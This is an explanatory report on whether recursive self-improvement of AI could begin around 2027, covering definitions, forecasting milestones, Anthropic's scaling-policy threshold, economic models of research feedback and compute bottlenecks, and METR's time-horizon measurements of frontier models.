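# Whether AI could begin recursive self-improvement around 2027, and which lab is best placed to reach it first

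## What recursive self-improvement means and what would count as its beginning

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it remained a topic for philosophers and futurists until about 2025, when AI companies began to give much of their own programming to the models they were building. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to take over the research will likely arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work. Others find that too early, but part of the disagreement is about whether RSI begins when AI doubles the speed of a lab's programmers or only when it replaces the lab's researchers.

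Only a few companies train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic makes Claude and has published figures on how much of the company's own work Claude does. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and its underlying GPT models, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Meta trains its own large models. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok. In China, the main developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. They release many of their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

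Much of the evidence about these companies comes from three outside organizations. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls METR independent but notes its close ties to the industry it monitors. Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks computing power and model performance, and combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo founded it after he broke with OpenAI in 2024, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

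### How a frontier model is built, and what AI does already

Work on a new model starts with ideas, such as a different architecture, better training data, or a change in how the model learns from its errors. Engineers turn an idea into code, and researchers test it on small models because a full-size trial would cost too much. A lab's experiment compute, the chips it sets aside for these trials, limits how many ideas it can test. Ideas that work in the trials go into a main training run, which uses a large share of the lab's chips for weeks or months. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it practises on simulated tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Staff evaluate the resulting model's abilities and safety, and use what they find to develop the next round of ideas.

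AI is used in all of these steps, though very unevenly, and its use is most advanced in coding. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Models also help to keep training runs going. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and in about two hours it found the debugging flag responsible, which would normally have taken two to three days. *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training. It also reports that Google DeepMind has applied AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate algorithms and keeps the ones that score best, to data-centre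 scheduling, chip design and AI training.

Reinforcement learning needs many practice tasks, which are laborious to make. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of a supplier who hires an expert in cross-border buyouts to design a simulated office, with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. Labs buy thousands of such environments. The post argues that AI agents now speed up every part of this process and could even interview the expert.

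People will probably keep their role longest at the start and end of the research process, deciding what to try and interpreting the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. Anthropic counts research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, among the advantages its human staff still have.

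Not all of this is recursive. An agent that makes a training program run faster has improved a product without getting better at finding the next improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) distinguishes between making the products of research more efficient, which is what most automated research does, and improving the research process itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose distinction *ReSI* (2026) adopts, reserves the word "recursive" for systems in which each version is better than the last at improving the versions after it. At a frontier lab, the research agent improves through the model it runs on. Faster training code gives the lab a stronger Claude or GPT, which then does the next round of research. The loop is therefore delayed by the time it takes to train the new model and put it to work.

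### From Good's machine to AI 2027

In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine far surpassing any human at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI as a field, considered hyperbolic growth as a form this might take. The rate of hyperbolic growth rises with the quantity that is growing, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth, so on paper the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), traces many later fast take-off scenarios to this possibility. It adds that in real systems friction usually bends such curves into an S long before that date, and that nobody knows where the friction will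 set in for AI research.

The term came later, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized it. Its first use may have been in his paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", from around 2002, according to Heusser (2026) in *Recursive Self-Improvement*. Yudkowsky went on to argue for a fast take-off in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued for a slow one in "Takeoff speeds". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership.

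Good's machine improves itself alone. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement (RSI), asks what the "self" is, which is a fair question when an AI company includes thousands of staff and a great many chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats RSI as a property of the whole research system of models, people and computers, rather than of one isolated agent. This fits current practice better than Good's picture does.

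The year 2027 entered the debate through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, has its AI agents take over first its coding and then its research. In the scenario, the step from full automation of coding to superintelligence takes place over the course of 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates, with even odds of arrival before and after, were somewhat later, so the title was not the firm prediction readers often took it for.

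### Three things that "beginning" can mean

The weakest claim is acceleration, meaning that AI measurably speeds up AI research. A lab can show this by comparing its current pace of research with its earlier pace, if it can rule out other causes such as more staff or more chips.

A stronger claim is that the speed-up compounds, feeding on itself and growing. Suppose a lab's model becomes 10% better, its extra help yields a further 5% that the lab would otherwise have missed, and that 5% yields another 2.5%. If each gain continues to be half the last, the total levels off at 20%. If the gains are instead 10%, 12% and then 14.4%, they keep growing until something such as ideas or chips runs out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* treats the shift from the first pattern to the second as crossing a stability boundary, not as reaching a particular level of intelligence. Mowshowitz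 (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that RSI has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. By then, people are increasingly out of the loop, and progress is speeding up in a way that one should expect to continue.

Full RSI means that AI builds its successor without human researchers. Anthropic calls this simply "RSI", and says that it has not reached this point and that RSI is not inevitable.

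Compounding and full RSI can each occur without the other. In one future Anthropic describes, people set the direction of research for the foreseeable future while the gains compound. In some runs of the simulation behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI takes over all the research, but the intelligence explosion then fizzles out until the lab gets more computing power.

Whether RSI has begun can depend on how it is defined, as a hypothetical lab shows. Before AI helped, the lab's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) grew threefold every six months. In 2027 it grows ninefold in each half of the year, though the lab buys chips and hires people no faster than usual. If acceleration is enough, RSI has begun, because the lab makes two years' progress in one and AI is the likely reason. If the speed-up has to grow, there is no sign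 of RSI, because the second half of the year goes no faster than the first. Full RSI has clearly not begun, because the lab's researchers still choose the experiments. If effective compute instead grew 27-fold in the second half, the lab would go from two to three times its old pace. The case for compounding would then be much stronger, though two half-years are weak evidence of a trend.

If the lab's pace doubles and then holds steady, a self-improvement loop may still be working, but only just enough to keep up with harder problems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a lab which moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the doubled pace.

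### The milestones, and Anthropic's threshold

Forecasters prefer milestones with a more precise test than "RSI has begun". The AI Futures Project's milestones come up throughout the debate. The first two are defined by a choice a company might face, and the third by a comparison with human experts.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC) as the point when a leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's model, such an AI uses 5% of the lab's computing power to match the output of the lab's human coders working without AI.

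A lab with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would do better with AI researchers alone than with a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. A SAR needs research taste as well as coding skill. In the model, the required taste equals that of a staff of only top researchers.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. For example, the AI Futures Project says such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

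The expected order is AC, then SAR, then TED-AI. The first part follows from the definitions, since a SAR must also qualify as an AC. Automated coding lets a lab run experiments faster until it runs short of compute for them. After that, choosing better experiments matters more than writing code faster. The length of the gap between AC and SAR therefore depends largely on how good the AI's research taste is when coding is automated. The step from SAR to TED-AI is the least certain, and the AI Futures Project itself calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

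SAR is close to full RSI but not identical to it. The test compares AI alone with people alone, so a lab that passes it might still get better results by using both, or might keep people in charge out of caution. SAR marks the point at which a lab could realistically do the research without people.

Anthropic has its own threshold, which matters because it triggers safety measures and the company must publicly judge itself against it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that the models could fully substitute for all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions.

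- Anthropic observes, or expects, capabilities to advance at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at double the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the research.
- It is plausible that the doubling comes in substantial part from the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

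Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a lab that used to gain ninefold a year, by tripling both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency, now gains about 81-fold. Making every researcher twice as productive would not be enough, because doubling an input does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The replacement test is close to SAR but looks somewhat easier, since it compares the models with Anthropic's staff rather than with the world's best researchers. A lab could meet the acceleration test well before the replacement test, and perhaps before AC. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation.

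Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to exclude cases where overall progress is flat or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that AI may only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, in which case the current trend will most likely continue. It says the threshold should capture the onset of dramatic RSI, and admits that this has been hard to define. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The imaginary lab with its two ninefold half-years would meet the requirement for speed, but its managers would still have to judge whether the trend pointed to more acceleration, which again raises the question of compounding.

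## Economic models of the feedback loop

Economists have long studied whether research speeds up further research, mostly in industries such as farming and semiconductors, where each advance tends to make the next one harder to find. Several have now adapted their models to AI. In these models, a lab uses chips and staff time to develop better algorithms, which then help with the next round of research. The gains compound only if that help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new advances.

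### How much AI must be helping if progress has doubled

Algorithmic efficiency is the part of effective compute that research improves. It doubles when a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the training compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by about eleven each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. The figure for algorithms is probably the least certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because some cover only the first stage of training.

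Cotra uses this structure to work backwards from METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. Suppose that software normally supplies a share s of progress, counted in doublings, and that chips supply the rest, 1 − s. AI research does not make the chips arrive any sooner, so software has to provide the whole speed-up. If software advances x times as fast as usual, total progress runs at (1 − s) + sx times its usual pace. For total progress to double,

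x = (1 + s) / s

This gives a factor of 3 if software supplies half of normal progress, and 2.5 if it supplies two-thirds. In Anthropic's policy example, the lab's yearly gain rises from ninefold to 81-fold. If its compute still triples, its efficiency has to grow 27-fold, which is three years' worth of software progress in one. Cotra's range is also 2.5 to 3, but she widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

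Faster software progress requires more research, which takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, so research input is the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Tripling research input with the same chips then takes nine times the labour. A software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9, meaning that researchers and engineers without AI would have to work 4 to 9 times faster to match what they do with it. Hiring nine times the staff would achieve much less than making the existing staff nine times faster, since people in large teams duplicate work and wait for one another.

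That uplift is enough only at first, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose a lab's efficiency normally triples in a year, and a fourfold uplift from AI doubles the pace of its software progress. After six months the lab has made a threefold gain instead of the usual 1.7-fold, putting it ahead of schedule by a factor of 1.7. If research gets harder in proportion, the lab then needs 1.7 times the research input to keep up the new pace. With no extra chips, that means three times the labour, so the uplift has to rise from fourfold to twelvefold.

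Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is about 10, but thinks it could plausibly be much higher or lower. If software progress had instead run at three times its usual pace for those six months, the same arithmetic would give an uplift of 81, which is hard to believe of any lab. A figure near 10 makes most sense if software progress has sped up by a factor closer to 2 than 3, or if it accelerated gradually.

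### The returns parameter

Cotra's calculation is about how much AI helps now. Whether that help will grow by itself depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. If r is high enough, a lab could have a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms accelerate progress without any growth in hardware.

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe growth in whole economies. Applied to AI, it reads

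growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (efficiency)^β

The exponent λ is lower when researchers working at the same time get in each other's way, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the efficiency of algorithms doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so research input rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to efficiency raised to the power λ − β. It rises with every advance if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1.

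The size of r also affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, the next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite in less than two years. If r is 1.2, they take 5.3 and 4.8 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after about four and a half years. If r is 0.8, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. A value just above 1 therefore counts as an explosion in theory, but would make little visible difference within a year.

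In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined past software progress and argued that a software intelligence explosion was possible. Davidson followed up with Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in which he judged the returns to software research comfortably high enough for one, provided that a compute shortage does not impose a hard limit.

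Later estimates of r are closer to the threshold of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) first measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide ranges. When they instead used the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget, they got a value just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, reasoning that efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year.

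Both measures of research input are incomplete. A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields, and a count of one lab's staff leaves out the academic research the lab drew on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the labs have, so including it would raise r. The derivation also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous, while most people who worry about an intelligence explosion expect them to become smarter. Nobody knows how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

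These estimates also count experiment compute as part of the input, but in a software-only loop the number of chips stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. In a Cobb-Douglas function, only the remaining third of the input grows, which cuts every estimate of r by a factor of three and puts them all below 1. This is probably the strongest numerical case against a software intelligence explosion. It depends on whether better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which is part of the dispute over compute discussed below.

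Labs keep buying chips, so a feedback loop that would die out on fixed hardware can still speed up progress. Suppose r is 1, labour and compute matter equally, and a lab's chips and staff both triple every year. With human researchers, algorithmic efficiency also triples every year. If AI takes over the research, and the number of AI researchers grows with both chips and efficiency, software progress settles at ninefold a year. Effective compute then grows 27-fold a year instead of ninefold, which is one and a half times the old pace. In this example, full automation produces neither an explosion nor the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

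### The reproduction number and the 15% threshold

Two papers from September 2026 express the condition for compounding as something a lab could in principle measure. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines a "recursive reproduction number", much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose a small improvement in an AI's research ability could raise a lab's research productivity by 10%, but only half of that gain remains after the lab checks the AI's work and builds it into the next model, leaving 5%. If the same improvement uses up enough easy ideas to make further progress 4% harder, the reproduction number is 5 divided by 4, or 1.25. Gains compound when the number is above 1 and die away when it is below 1.

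A lab's underlying speed cancels out of this ratio. More money, staff or chips make the lab faster, but in the simplest version of the model they don't affect whether its gains are self-sustaining. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A lab could also cross the threshold some time before anyone noticed the acceleration.

Labs also learn from one another, through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Suppose two labs each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, and each improvement at one also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other. Neither could keep the loop going alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The industry could then enter a self-amplifying phase without any single company reaching one first.

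Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related condition and try to estimate the quantities in it. For progress to keep accelerating even if a lab's staff, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, the product of three quantities must exceed 1: the return to research, the amount by which a more capable model increases research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms increase the model's capability.

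In past data, multiplying effective compute by 2.7 has raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. If each point adds around 15% to a lab's research effort, that gain multiplies the effort by roughly 2.7. With a return to research of 1, meaning that efficiency rises in proportion to research effort, this produces another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, which is just enough to sustain the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

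The return so far looks lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold uplift from Claude, which works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also covers only labour, not all research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort, which is a little over 4% per point.

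This average probably understates the current return, since the help from each new model has been growing. Cotra's tenfold estimate came out less than two months later. With equal weights, a rise in labour uplift from 4 to 10 would clear the 15% threshold only if the index rose by about three points or fewer. The calibration is therefore decent evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining up to mid-2026, but weak evidence about 2027.

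Even a lab that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI will probably speed up some kinds of improvement more than others, and some have little room left to improve. If the low-level code that runs on a lab's chips is already at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up in the areas where AI helps most, then stalls when it depends on the others. There is also a slower loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of the calibration, but it could keep progress accelerating after the software loop has weakened.

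### The dispute over experiment compute

Automating research gives a lab a great deal more labour without giving it more chips. In a Cobb-Douglas function extra labour always helps, though by less and less. Sceptics think AI research is closer to cooking with one oven, where additional cooks soon stop making a difference. Economists describe this with a function that has a parameter for substitutability, ρ:

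research output = [½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ)

As ρ approaches 0 this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. When ρ is negative, output has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. Studies of American manufacturing suggest a ρ of about −0.4, and Epoch AI researchers used that figure to argue that a software-only explosion would fizzle before efficiency had improved even tenfold. With compute held fixed, the functions give these speeds for software progress, relative to the starting pace:

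| Labour multiplied by | Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

For a lab with a labour uplift of around 10, the choice of function matters only modestly. It becomes decisive after research is automated, when the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold or more. Anyone who cites a tight bottleneck to play down a speed-up that has already happened must also accept that a larger labour uplift was needed to produce it. If ρ is −0.4 and software is advancing three times as fast, the labour uplift has to be about 22 rather than 9.

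Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main bottleneck. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute.

Davidson accepts that compute could become a limit, but he doubts that estimates from manufacturing show when. The studies behind them cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates of ρ tend to move closer to 0 over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganize around whatever is abundant, and fast AI researchers might reorganize a lab in weeks. Davidson also finds the implied ceilings implausible. If ρ were −0.4, even an unlimited supply of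 superintelligent researchers would speed up algorithmic progress less than sixfold, although they could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early.

His most important reply is that labs need compute only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together, so it is no longer right to cut r by the whole compute share.

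One objection is that useful experiments have to be close in size to the newest models, so experiments grow as models do, and better algorithms do not increase the number a lab can run. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world's capacity for such near-frontier experiments shrank, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but it does not show that labs could shrink their experiments indefinitely.

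In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well compute and research labour substitute for each other. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so if labs responded by shifting heavily towards compute, it is probably a good substitute for labour. The analysis gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that the inputs are substitutes. But the estimate fell to −0.10 when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, though this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

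A software intelligence explosion is plausible under the first result, but under the second it would require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The data are too thin to choose between the two results. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures the study assumes that every lab's research compute was always one-third of its training compute. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments roughly constant, although the second estimate depends on measuring that number.

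*Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that the debate has focused too much on ρ. The substitution function describes what a lab can produce in a single period, but an explosion depends on how progress accumulates over time. Even if extra labour adds little this month, the ideas it produces may make the same chips and researchers more productive next month. This is a fair criticism of inferring a permanent speed limit from the table. It is weaker if frontier experiments are the true input, because better algorithms would not increase their number.

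A limited supply of chips could also reduce the value of new algorithms after researchers find them. Much of the algorithmic progress to date has helped mainly at large scale, according to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If that continues, a lab with a fixed stock of chips could discover excellent algorithms and gain little from them. But researchers may have looked for ideas that work at scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and they might look for different ones if that growth stopped.

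Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0. In spring 2025 he gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion equal to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. With ρ in his range, the compute bottleneck hardly matters until AI has multiplied research labour many thousandfold. Scarce compute looks more likely to limit how far the loop can run than to prevent it from starting, although the frontier-experiment result would overturn that conclusion if better data confirmed it.

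### Lossy self-improvement and other friction

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is now central to building AI but expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he argues that friction reduces the gains from each cycle of the loop. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

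The equations already account for some of this through the exponent β. Lambert's more distinctive point is that AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere. As a doctoral student he saw great excitement about AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

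Lambert also doubts that labs can make use of thousands of agents. A researcher may benefit from running three or four at once, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. AI managers might assign the work instead, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem because copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a tenth of a job cannot be sped up, the whole job can get at most ten times faster, however fast the rest goes.

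This plausibly explains why the reproduction number might stay below 1, but it doesn't estimate how much is lost at each step. A tenfold speed-up would also be enormous by ordinary standards, so 2027 could be dramatic even if improvement is lossy. AI has since gone beyond tuning single numbers, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and a proof about how solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations can break down. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, and Lambert is worried about research where success is hard to define.

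The length of training runs also slows the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that when research is fast, this delay limits the rate of improvement. With a reproduction number of 1.25 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow by at most 25% every six months, however many researchers the lab has. Labs can avoid part of the delay because better tools for agents and faster code for running a model take effect without a new training run. They can also update an existing model more often instead of starting again. But some experiments have to finish before others can begin, so labs cannot eliminate the delay entirely.

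The feedback loop also depends on whether a lab can tell if an AI's research is any good. If AI agents produce ten times as many results and people have to check them all, checking becomes the bottleneck. If the checks are automatic but weak, the lab builds on improvements that are not real. This could happen with results like the ones from Anthropic's Claude agents that did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. Both problems lower the reproduction number by reducing the share of each gain that survives. Better automatic evaluation would raise that share. A lab could also keep people closely involved without losing much, as long as it reviewed and used the AI's work efficiently.

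Weak evaluation could also make progress uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Coding, mathematics and algorithm tuning are easy to verify, so the loop could accelerate there while judgement and vision improve much more slowly. A lab might then have self-improving AI research for some time without getting AI that beats experts at everything, though a breakthrough in how models learn could quickly extend the gains to other abilities.

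The equations establish the conditions under which progress would drive further progress, but using them to predict a date requires measurements that the labs have mostly not published. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI models, and almost nothing on how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The old averages may also be going out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that would fill some of the gaps, but for now forecasters must estimate many of the inputs by judgement, and modest changes to them can move the predicted date by years. The December 2025 forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than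 the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

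## Tests of AI systems on research and engineering tasks

Most of what outsiders know about AI's research ability comes from scoring public models on software engineering or machine learning tasks. These tests show fast progress on well-defined work, and they are the main source of the trend lines that forecasters extend into 2027. They are much less informative about whether AI could run a research programme.

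### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon turns a model's results on many tasks into a single length of time. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If this doesn't produce a reliable time for a task, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

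An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and half of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is one hour, its 50% horizon is five hours, and the curve predicts 20% success on tasks of 25 hours.

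A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task, and an employee who knew the code would often finish sooner, so an agent with a five-hour horizon can't necessarily do work that takes such an employee five hours. An agent's success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

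### The trend and the shortage of hard tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated. The trend since 2019 stayed the same, but the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (4.3 months), which is about sevenfold growth a year.

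The change came partly from the choice of tasks. On the new suite one early version of GPT-4 lost 57% of its estimated horizon while GPT-5 gained 55%, which makes the line between them steeper without any new model. METR's estimates since then have continued to rise quickly:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
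| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide because METR can locate the 50% point only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Of the 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Once a model solves most of these long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on a few failures and guesses about how long people would need. METR therefore warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

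Replacement tasks are expensive. To time a week-long task properly, METR would have to hire several experts for a week each, and some would fail. Long projects are also hard to turn into tasks that a newcomer can start without background knowledge and a program can score.

With few hard tasks left, small statistical decisions have large effects on the measured horizons. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to a quarter. The first four rows of the table predate that correction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, added uncertainty about how long the tasks take people to METR's analysis. If those times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all versions of the analysis. This is fairly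 reassuring for forecasting dates, because if horizons double every four months, an error of 2.3 times moves a milestone by only about five months.

However, a doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed for a curved relation between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI, rather than assuming a straight line. They found the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 was therefore easier than it looked, but the growth since then was not.

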